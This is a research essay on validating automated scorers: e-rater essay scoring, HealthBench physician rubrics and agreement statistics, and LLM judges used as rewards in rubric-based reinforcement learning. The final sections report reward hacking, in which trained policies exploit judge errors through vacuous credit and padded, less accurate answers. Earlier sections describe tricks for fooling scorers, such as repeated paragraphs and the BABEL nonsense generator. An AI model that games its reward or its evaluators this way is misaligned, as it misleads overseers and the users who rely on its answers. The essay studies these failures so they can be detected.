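ETS writes a rubric for a six-point scale, trains raters to apply it, and has them score a sample of essays. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) describes the early version of e-rater, a program that extracted 50 to 60 features from each essay, including the number of subordinate clauses, the use of phrases such as "in conclusion", and how closely the vocabulary resembled that of essays with high scores. A regression picked the 8 to 12 features that best predicted the raters' scores and gave each a weight. To grade a new essay, the program added up the weighted features and rounded the total to a whole number.

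The second version of e-rater uses a small, fixed set of features. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) lists measures of grammar, usage, mechanics, style, organization, development and vocabulary. These are proxies for good writing. For example, e-rater measures development by the average length of an essay's parts, such as its main points and supporting ideas. It measures organization by how closely those parts match a standard five-paragraph essay.

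ETS then compares the engine's scores on new essays with those of raters who had the same training. This check is more independent than asking one rule author to check their own rules, but every rater has learned the same idea of a good essay. In *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), the National Council of Teachers of English objected that machines match people only because testing companies train people to score like machines. For example, it said companies tell raters not to judge whether an essay's facts are accurate.

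Attali and Burstein agree that matching the raters isn't enough. They point out that scores based only on an essay's length can agree with raters' scores almost as well as raters' scores agree with each other, though such scoring is clearly not valid.

### The acceptance rules

*A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) proposed rules for deciding when an engine is good enough to use alongside human raters in an important test. The table shows the rules as Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012), including Williamson, applied them to the GRE.

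| Check | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the engine's features fit the rubric and the purpose of the test? | None | An engine can predict scores without measuring what the test is for |
| Correlation and weighted kappa with human scores | At least 0.70 | The engine should account for about half of the variance in scores |
| Loss compared with the agreement between two humans | At most 0.10 | An engine can reach 0.70 and still be much worse than a second rater |
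| Difference between average human and machine scores | At most 0.15 standard deviations | The engine should not be harsher or more lenient overall |
| The same difference within each group of test takers | At most 0.10 standard deviations | Opposite errors for two groups can cancel out in the overall average |
| Relations with outside variables, such as grades | None | Human scores are imperfect too |
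| Simulated effect on reported scores | None | ETS needs to know how many results would change |

The 0.70 threshold is a convention based on squaring the correlation. Since 0.70² is 0.49, it allows about half of the variance to come from something else.

Most of these rules treat the human score as correct. Even the comparison of group averages can't reveal a bias that the raters share with the engine. Comparing scores with outside variables can expose a shared fault, but the rule for that comparison sets no threshold. The first rule can also help if someone has defined what the test should measure. A widely publicized 2012 study by Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner reported that machines scored student essays as accurately as people did. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects that the study never defined writing ability and that half of its samples were one-paragraph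 responses rather than essays.

Ramineni and colleagues tested e-rater on more than 750,000 GRE essays. The essays were either "issue" essays, in which test takers argue for their own view, or "argument" essays, in which they critique someone else's reasoning. On issue essays, e-rater's correlation with a human rater was 0.06 higher than the correlation between two human raters. Its average score differed from the human average by 0.01 standard deviations on issue essays and 0.02 on argument essays.

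These overall figures average over large differences between groups. On issue essays, e-rater scored test takers in mainland China as much as 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. On argument essays, it scored African American test takers as much as 0.18 standard deviations lower. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) suggest that coaching schools in mainland China teach students to memorize long passages of grammatical, all-purpose text. Human raters mark such passages down for being off topic, but e-rater didn't detect the problem.

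Perelman has proposed a different explanation, that e-rater misses most errors with "a" and "the", which Mandarin speakers often make. But Mandarin is also the main language of Taiwan, where a later ETS study found average issue scores of 2.73 from e-rater and 2.76 from humans. The averages for mainland China were 3.41 and 2.96. Memorization therefore seems the better explanation. Expert raters in the later study also reread essays on which e-rater and humans disagreed most. They concluded that e-rater gave too much credit for length, was too lenient about language errors and sometimes undervalued content.

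### Grades and other writing

Powers and colleagues compared GRE essay scores with evidence from outside the test. About 900 students each wrote one issue essay and one argument essay. They also supplied two pieces of coursework and reported their grades, their writing accomplishments and how well they thought they wrote. The table shows how this evidence correlated with the essay scores given by human raters and by e-rater.

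| Evidence from outside the test | Two human raters | One human rater | e-rater | One human and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, using trained essay readers' grades | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Students' comparison of their writing with their peers' | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Overall grade average | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
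| Coursework, using professors' grades | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Accomplishments, such as publications | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

In the same study, e-rater's scores were within one point of a human rater's 94% of the time. If all six scores were equally common, chance alone would produce 44%. Despite this high agreement, e-rater's scores were less closely related than a single human rater's to almost every outside sign of writing skill. The comparison may be a little unfair to e-rater, because the researchers had only 101 to 149 essays per topic to train it on, and it normally needed at least 250.

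None of the correlations is high, partly because the outside evidence is noisy. Two pieces of coursework by the same student correlated at only 0.40. Even a perfect measure of writing skill could not have correlated much above 0.75 with the pair.

Some of the outside evidence is less independent than the rest. The human raters' biggest advantage was on coursework that trained essay readers had graded, and those readers may have shared the raters' idea of good writing. When Powers and colleagues used the professors' grades for the coursework instead, the advantage of two human raters over e-rater shrank from 0.14 to 0.04. Professors' standards vary, which lowers all the correlations, so shared training may not be the only reason the advantage shrank.

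By 2012 the result had changed. Ramineni and colleagues found that e-rater's scores were generally more closely related to other GRE sections, undergraduate grades, and whether English was the test taker's best language than human scores were. The newer e-rater may have measured writing better, or it may just have been more consistent than people. The result could also reflect the choice of outside variables. An engine that rewards unusual words will probably correlate well with a verbal test of unusual words, whether or not the essays it scores highly make good arguments.

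### Essays written to mislead the engine

Outside variables test a scorer on ordinary essays, whose writers mostly try to write well. In *Stumping e-rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues instead invited writing experts, linguists and students to trick the program. They told the writers how e-rater worked, including which cue words it looked for, and asked each writer for some essays that would score higher than they deserved and others that would score lower. Two trained raters, who didn't know what the writers were trying to do, also scored the essays.

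The 27 writers produced 63 essays. The two human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. E-rater came within one point of a human rater 65% of the time, compared with 94% on ordinary essays. The writers were right about 26 of the 30 essays they predicted e-rater would score too generously, and e-rater gave three of those at least three points too many. They were right about only 10 of the 24 essays they predicted it would score too harshly.

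The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other writers succeeded with faulty logic or rambling, as long as they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) found that adding topic-specific vocabulary to e-rater raised its correlation with a human rater only from 0.79 to 0.80 on GRE issue essays. The gain was more likely small because fluent writers usually reason fairly well too, so a formula can predict scores on ordinary essays without measuring reasoning. They concluded instead that content had not been an important consideration in the human scores, but in the earlier study, where trick essays separated fluency from reasoning, the raters evidently noticed when an essay made no sense.

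In 2014, Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, took this further by working with three undergraduates to build a program that turns up to three keywords into a nonsense essay. Perelman (2020) describes the program in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*. A typical sentence reads, "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice website for the GRE. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000.

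E-rater relied on essay length and rare words, which had predicted high scores because good writers tended to write long essays and use rare words. But a program could produce long, meaningless essays full of rare words, and this problem was clear without comparing e-rater with more raters.

### The testing companies' replies

ETS responded to these studies partly by adding detectors. Later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters, and other filters screen for off-topic essays. In 2018 ETS researchers also reported a detector for Perelman's nonsense essays. Perelman replies that the detector solves the wrong problem, since no student could run the generator during an exam. But students can memorize rare words and pad their sentences, and the detector probably won't catch that. Perelman also notes that the updated e-rater still gave a 5 to most of the essays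 in two of the ETS study's five sets of nonsense essays.

A more important safeguard is that ETS, after finding the differences between groups, chose to use e-rater only as a check on human scores for the GRE. One person scores each essay, and if e-rater's score is within half a point, the person's score stands. Otherwise a second person scores the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores. Ramineni and colleagues expected that 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would need a second rater. Because a person reads every essay, nonsense that e-rater scores highly should still get a low score.

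Some evidence supports using e-rater to check a human rater's scores. Monaghan and Bridgeman (2005) report a study of 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice, in which researchers used scores from one sitting to predict the final score from the other. With one human rater per essay, 72.9% of predictions were within half a point. With the e-rater check, 75.5% were, almost as good as the 76.6% for two human raters. Averaging one human score with e-rater's did best, at 77.7%. However, the final scores came from raters with the same training, so this test is partly circular.

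Some ETS researchers have questioned whether automated scores should be judged against human ratings. Attali and Burstein cite a 1998 warning against this from Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar, who argued that raters are highly fallible, so adjusting a scoring engine to match them can make it worse. ETS (2013) also acknowledged that little is known about how raters reach their judgments, which could weaken confidence in programs designed to imitate raters.

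A broader reply is that validity belongs to a stated use of scores, not to the scoring engine. The measurement theorist Michael Kane developed this idea into the argument-based approach to validity. The tester states the conclusion the scores are supposed to support, sets out each step of reasoning from a person's performance to that conclusion, and looks for evidence on every step, especially the doubtful ones.

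For the GRE, the reasoning goes from one essay to a score, then to how the person would do on other topics, then to their writing in graduate school, and finally to an admissions decision. Agreement with raters mainly helps show how well the score reflects the essay. To test whether scores carry over to other topics, Attali and Burstein compared essays by the same students on different topics and found e-rater more consistent than human raters. The correlations with coursework and grades provide evidence about writing outside the test, though they concern undergraduate work. The differences between groups matter most for admissions, where a score that is too high or too low can affect who gets a place.

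This approach explains why e-rater can be acceptable as a check on a tired rater but not as the only grader. One weakness is that a testing company can claim only a limited use for its scores while the people who receive them rely on them for more. ETS might claim only that e-rater measures vocabulary, accuracy and fluency, but a university that sees a writing score will probably assume it reflects the quality of the applicant's arguments. Builders of reward models can't limit their claims as easily, because training usually has no human rater who reads every output.

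### Newer engines and language models

Language models can respond to an essay's meaning, so they would presumably recognize Perelman's essays as nonsense. But testing bodies still rely heavily on agreement with human raters. The measures in the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on the state's school tests, included exact agreement and weighted kappa. LanguageCert, which runs English tests, compared its automated scorer with trained human markers in a first phase of validation but did not examine effects on subgroups in detail. Avant Assessment (2026) advertises its scorer as "100% reliable" because it always gives the same response the same score. The audit of 21 judges showed that this kind of consistency is a poor guide to quality.

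One proposed improvement is to compare the engine with the average score that many raters would give an essay instead of a single rating. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, study a statistic for this:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting T) / (variance of T)

T is the average score a response would get from an unlimited number of raters. Unlike weighted kappa, PRMSE doesn't penalize the engine for the raters' random errors. The two statistics can differ sharply. Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question with a weighted kappa of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. However, T still includes any bias the raters share.

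Researchers studying language models have also begun to examine whether good results depend on the test conditions. In *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored middle and high school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. With a detailed rubric, example answers and human oversight, its kappa with human raters was between 0.73 and 0.75, and the process took less labor than human scoring. When the researchers removed the human oversight and the context in the prompts together, kappa fell to −0.05. It isn't clear which removal mattered more, but the high agreement evidently depended on the whole procedure, not the model alone.

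Another possible criterion is whether a scorer's feedback helps people write better. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that scores a draft against a rubric, explains each score and suggests changes. In an experiment with 48 people, those who used the tool improved their writing more than those who had a plain rubric or ordinary written feedback from a language model, and they found the tool more helpful. But a language-model judge measured the improvement, and Bai and colleagues validated that judge mainly by showing that it agreed with expert ratings, including those of two experts they recruited. A more independent measure would have been to ask the intended readers whether the revised drafts were clearer or more persuasive.

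## Doctors grading AI answers by rubrics doctors wrote

ETS could compare e-rater's scores with students' grades and coursework. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025, has no outside evidence of that kind. Most of its conversations are synthetic, with no patient whose recovery could show whether the answer was good. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and physicians also supplied the labels for checking its judge.

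HealthBench is a benchmark used to compare finished models, not a reward used to train them. But developers increasingly train models on similar rubrics, and HealthBench comes with an unusually large public record of how doctors apply its rubrics.

### How HealthBench works

The benchmark has 5,000 conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the rubrics, one for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 items in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points. One gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. Another subtracts 8 points for telling someone who missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each item. The score is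 the sum of the points for the items met, divided by the most points an answer could earn.

Most HealthBench items apply to one conversation, but 34 shared items, approved by several physicians, cover important behaviors such as sending people to emergency care. Physicians marked whether answers met these shared items, and OpenAI compared their decisions with those of GPT-4.1, the judge, which had a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples before using the judge in a study of Google's AI-written search summaries. It found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between the judge and physicians, and 0.681 between one physician and another.

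Doctors don't agree with each other very well, and the argument for the judge is that it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. When two doctors judged whether an answer met a rubric item, they disagreed 22.5% of the time. Overall, doctors marked items as met 77% of the time. If the two doctors in a pair are equally strict, these figures imply a kappa of about 0.36. They also imply that when one doctor says an answer fails an item, a second doctor agrees only about half the time.

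### Which jobs the physicians did

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that 186 of the 262 physicians supplied the labels. The rule authors and the labelers therefore came from the same group. The data identify graders only by anonymous codes, so the published record doesn't show whether physicians graded answers against items they had helped write or approve.

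Several physicians from different countries had to approve each shared item, so these items are unlikely to reflect one person's taste, though they could still reflect the profession's. The patients who would receive the advice did none of these jobs.

The check also leaves out most of the benchmark because it covers only the 34 shared items. It doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the thousands of items that physicians wrote for single conversations, or whether a second physician would have wanted those items in the rubric.

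### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 labels on 29,511 cases and found that the grading physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the labels, the rubric item for 15.8%, and everything else for 81.8%.

The physician's share is small because few graders were consistently strict or lenient. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the disagreement rate changed by only 0.06 percentage points. The item's share is larger because answers meet some items much more often than others.

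Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to physicians reacting differently to individual cases. This overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for the answer. Suppose one answer clearly tells the user to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't. Two physicians will agree on how to label each answer, but the difference between the two labels still counts toward the 81.8%. As a rough correction, the variance due to disagreement for yes-or-no labels is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement over the same case therefore makes up about 60% of the variance, and real differences between answers make up a little over 20%.

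Disagreement among physicians is still the largest part, and it is hard to predict. The choice of rubric item explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians split, and no medical specialty differed reliably from any other. The most useful clue was missing information. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the user had left out something that a follow-up question could have supplied, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Benchmark builders could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing fuller scenarios, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

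In this analysis, 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are ties. A tie doesn't show whether doctors are evenly split or one grader holds a view that only one doctor in twenty shares. The analysis also can't separate lasting differences of opinion from lapses of attention, because no physician graded the same case twice. Lapses may be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

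The analysis also can't detect a bias that all 186 physicians share, such as a preference for more warnings than patients want.

### The Japanese and Chinese versions

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo et al., 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan, with 1,022 rubric items. A language model drafted the changes and a specialist revised them. Two other physicians then reviewed each rubric and, in the same session, marked whether an AI answer met each item. They agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. Raw agreement was slightly lower than on HealthBench, but kappa was higher because the Japanese labels were more evenly split.

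All nine candidate judges agreed with the final labels more closely than the two physicians agreed with each other, with macro-F1 between 0.795 and 0.851 compared with 0.756. The comparison is uneven because the final labels came from a later review that settled the physicians' disagreements. Against those labels, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any judge, but this comparison favors the physicians because their own labels went into the final ones. A third physician who had no part in the review would have been a fairer benchmark for the judges. Hisada and colleagues also acknowledge that the graders were refining the rubric while they graded, which makes the check close to circular.

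Zheng and colleagues built a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no items. They had 141 physicians construct the cases and a separate pool of 135 grade answers. Two groups from this pool graded the same answers from 11 AI models. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers.

| | HealthBench | Japanese version | Chinese benchmark |
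|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 between physicians | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Macro-F1 between judges and physicians' labels | 0.71 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Did the graders also work on the rubrics? | Same group, individual overlap unknown | Yes | No |

The best Chinese judge was a small model that Zheng and colleagues had trained on physicians' labels. The labels were for other models' answers, apparently to the same cases, so the judge had been trained to imitate these physicians' grading. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but it was much stricter, marking 37% of items as met compared with 51% and 54% for the two groups of physicians.

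Zheng and colleagues had different physicians write the rubrics and grade the answers, which made the Chinese check the least circular of the three. They also had physicians answer 285 of the cases and other physicians grade those answers, which met only 34% of the rubric items. The 11 AI models met between 40% and 52% across the whole benchmark, even with the stricter GPT-5.1 as the judge.

The models may give better answers than the doctors, most of whom were residents. Or the rubrics may require things that practicing doctors don't think are worth saying. Doctors agree fairly well on whether an answer meets a rubric item, but when they write answers themselves, they leave out two-thirds of the items.

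### Rules that fail in another country

The Japanese project also shows that a rule can be wrong for the people it affects. One conversation, originally from Brazil, concerns sudden chest pain, and its rubric gives 9 points for telling the user to call a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues generated 54 answers to the Japanese translation, and none earned those points. After the team changed the number in the rubric to 119, Japan's emergency number, 48 of the same 54 answers earned them. The change raised one answer's total score from 0.51 to 0.84.

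The ranking of the 18 models barely changed between the translated and adapted rubrics, so a leaderboard would not have revealed the problem. The problem would matter much more if the rubric were used as a reward, because a policy trained on the translated version could learn to give Japanese patients the wrong number.

Some of the faults had nothing to do with Japan. In one conversation, a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant asks how to feel less groggy. The original rubric gives 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose if fatigue builds up, and subtracts 10 for recommending such a change without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. An answer that suggests skipping a dose without mentioning the psychiatrist therefore scores −3 on these two items. Hisada and colleagues trace such contradictions to HealthBench's practice of merging rubrics from several physicians.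 One physician apparently found the suggestion helpful and another found it dangerous, but the combined score of −3 amounts to a minor penalty, which reflects neither view.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied this kind of conflict in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They used eight five-point scales with written descriptions of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice answers and discussing their differences.

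The doctors still agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087, for whether an answer was clear about the AI's limits, to 0.295, for active listening. For clarity about the AI's limits, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance.

Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement. The average deviation among the ratings was 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for answers about self-harm. It was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, and lowest, at 0.461, for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). So the psychiatrists disagreed only modestly more where mistakes are most dangerous.

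In interviews afterward, the psychiatrists described different priorities. For every answer, Psychiatrist A first asked, "could this hurt someone?" Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the answer would keep the person talking and lead them to seek help. Psychiatrist C considered how people from different cultures might interpret the same words, and worried that an AI system can't know a user's circumstances.

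These priorities explain the result on the AI's limits particularly well. C gave high marks only when the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C scored 332 of the 360 answers a 2. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so most of A's scores were between 3 and 5.

This also explains the negative alpha. C scored almost everything low, and alpha counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. The psychiatrists differed much more about how good the answers were overall than about which were better. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, others scored it low.

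For the other scales, the evidence that outlook caused the disagreement is weaker. The psychiatrists explained their ratings only after they had finished, and none of them rated the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individuals rating inconsistently. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every scale, but later treats high scores on the two harm scales as meaning more harm. It's therefore hard to tell whether C, who gave the highest scores on both, thought the answers were the most dangerous or the safest.

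### What averaging does to a real disagreement

Builders usually average such ratings. This works well when the raters disagree only because of careless mistakes, but if they hold different views, the average can favor an answer that none of them would choose.

In this invented example, two psychiatrists rate three answers to someone with suicidal thoughts. The first answer urges the person to get emergency help and says little else. The second is warm and attentive but mentions help only in passing. The third does a bit of both.

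| Answer | Safety-minded psychiatrist | Engagement-minded psychiatrist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency help | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Listens warmly | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Does a bit of both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A policy trained on the average will learn to write the third answer, which is neither psychiatrist's first choice. That answer may be a sensible compromise, or it may be too mild to get the person to a hospital and too brisk to keep them talking. We can't tell which from the ratings, because each psychiatrist would call a different answer best.

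Adding more raters makes the average steadier but doesn't solve the problem. If a company hires two more safety-minded psychiatrists, the first answer wins, even though nothing about the patients has changed. The experts also have unequal influence. Constant strictness has no effect in the kind of training described earlier, so a rater like C, who gives nearly everything a 2, hardly affects which answers win. Averaging would mostly discard C's objection to the answers, which was the strongest.

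A stricter rubric could improve agreement, but only by adopting C's position. For example, the team could require every answer to include a reminder that it comes from an AI, and all three psychiatrists could then apply that rule.

To keep the disagreement visible, Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical outlook before rating and that builders keep each outlook's scores separate. They also suggest sending the most disputed kinds of answers to a human reviewer. A crisis line could then use the scores of psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. Choosing whose scores to use is harder for the builders of a general chatbot, who don't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

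### Opinion where evidence exists

Psychiatrist B remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response", but many medical questions can be answered with stronger evidence than a doctor's opinion. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion, which evidence-based medicine ranks below clinical trials and systematic reviews. They warn that this can turn regional habits and individual quirks into a standard. The risk is greatest in poorer countries, because local guidelines may differ and HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases. The problem with the Brazilian emergency number supports their point about regions.

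They propose basing rewards on clinical practice guidelines and recording which version each reward uses. Items would count for more if their evidence rated higher on GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Eventually, the reward would also take account of what happened to patients, which would supply an independent criterion, but so far this step is only part of a roadmap.

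Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, built a similar benchmark for lung cancer from an American treatment guideline and the research behind it. An AI agent searches for evidence on each question, first in guidelines, then in systematic reviews, trials and weaker studies, and writes rubric items with citations. Some items earn credit and others describe errors, and a single catastrophic error fails the whole answer. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 rubric items.

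Taking the rules from a guideline lets readers check each one against its source. Opinion still enters, because panels of specialists write guidelines and have to use their judgment where trials are lacking. The GAPS team also relied on experts for validation, reporting 90% agreement with clinicians and a kappa of 0.77. Those clinicians didn't write the guideline, but they may well have learned from it.

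A rubric based on physicians' opinions can also miss whether an answer's sources support it. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's search summaries, and separately checked whether the cited pages supported the summaries' statements. They estimated that only 57% of the statements with citations were supported. A summary's accuracy score was unrelated to how well its sources supported it. This doesn't prove the rubrics wrong, because a statement can be true even if the cited page doesn't mention it.

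The best reply to Mutisya and colleagues is that much of what makes an answer good has never been tested in a trial. The GAPS pipeline drops invented patient cases for which it finds no adequate evidence, and only seven of its 92 questions deal with gaps or conflicts in the evidence. One example is how to manage a suspicious lung nodule in the second trimester of pregnancy, which the guideline doesn't address, though a doctor still has to advise the patient.

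HealthBench has even more questions of this sort. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the requirements in its shared items, and by majority vote about 70% were normative, meaning that they depend on a view of what is appropriate. For example, no guideline can specify exactly how much detail a frightened parent wants. The share that each model classified as normative ranged from 71% to 91%, so the category is loose.

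That is a good reason to ask doctors, but it doesn't make their answers right. Many normative items also rest on predictions, such as that a warning will get someone to the hospital or that a long explanation will confuse them. Researchers can test those predictions with patients, even if no trial has done so yet.

Where guidelines exist, rubric writers still have to choose among them. The Chinese benchmark's general criteria rank Chinese guidelines first and East Asian ones second, with American and European ones further down. The Japanese team replaced American blood pressure categories with Japanese ones, so the same blood pressure reading can call for different advice depending on which rubric the judge applies.

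## Models trained on rubrics and judged without them

HealthBench's agreement figures come from answers by models not trained on its rubrics. When a rubric is used as a reward, training shifts the policy's answers toward those that score higher, so the judge has to grade kinds of answers that were rare or absent when its builders checked it.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes an error that training could make more frequent. Judges sometimes give "vacuous credit", a high score on a rubric item for an empty assurance or generic safety advice when the required content is missing. Suppose 5 of 100 ordinary answers contain an empty assurance in place of the required content. If the judge wrongly credits those five and scores the other 95 correctly, it agrees with experts 95% of the time. But assurances are easy to write and earn reward, so training makes them more common. Once 60 of 100 answers contain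 one, agreement falls to 40%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

A judge's error harms training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes eight experiments in which researchers gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of them. In the other two, it probably produced the favored style too rarely for training to reinforce it. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show how much harm its errors will do in training.

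### The same rubrics under a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under two different judges. The judge marks each rubric item as met or unmet, and the reward is

reward = (weight of desirable items met + weight of undesirable items avoided) / total weight,

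where the weights of undesirable items count without their minus signs. Suppose a rubric has desirable items worth 5 and 3 and an undesirable item worth −2. An answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third earns (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. In practice, all the training items had positive weights, so only the first term mattered.

To find the judges' mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference from the training judge's scores comes from how each applied the rubric. Builders rarely train with judges this strong because of the cost. In a similar study, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much as its training judge.

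Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training judge had started crediting since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of those items, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the new items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the item weighted 5, the rate is 50%.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
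|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's medical answers | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| The same for science answers | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Macro-F1 with medical experts' labels | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Exploitation rate in medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate in science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical experts had labeled ordinary answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the two judges scored similarly against those labels, at 0.76 and 0.80. Based on those scores, a builder might reasonably have picked the cheaper judge.

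The exploitation rate started at 39%, even though the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of items on the untrained model's medical answers. Those answers met only about 29% of the rubric by weight, so roughly a third of the judge's credits were already wrong. The rate also covers only new credits, which include items that the judge passed by chance. Some randomness is normal, and even GPT-6 Astra gave varying totals to 24% of outputs when it graded each one four times, according to *RAR^2* (2026). The rise to 65% is better evidence than the starting rate that the policy was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. Versions of the policy with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise.

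The mistakes were of three kinds, each about a third of the total. The judge accepted an answer that met only one part of a multi-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Training with the weak judge still improved the medical policy somewhat. Its HealthBench score, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316. Yang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they trained another model, Qwen3-8B. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

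Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this. A judge that is always harsh gives lower scores throughout, but its harshness doesn't make its scores fall while the other judge's rise. They acknowledge that a judge's errors might change as the policy's style changes. Most of their results also come from single training runs.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap was smallest at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a builder could use it to decide when to stop training. But the gap measures how fully the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric is missing.

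### When the judge follows the rubric and the answers get worse

To look for omissions in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without them.

In the second comparison, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 overall. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

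Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this reversal to what the rubrics left out. Misapplied items can't explain it, because the panel itself preferred the trained model when it used the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a format, while less than 9% rewarded being correct or avoiding a fault. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. During training, the share of "include this" items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

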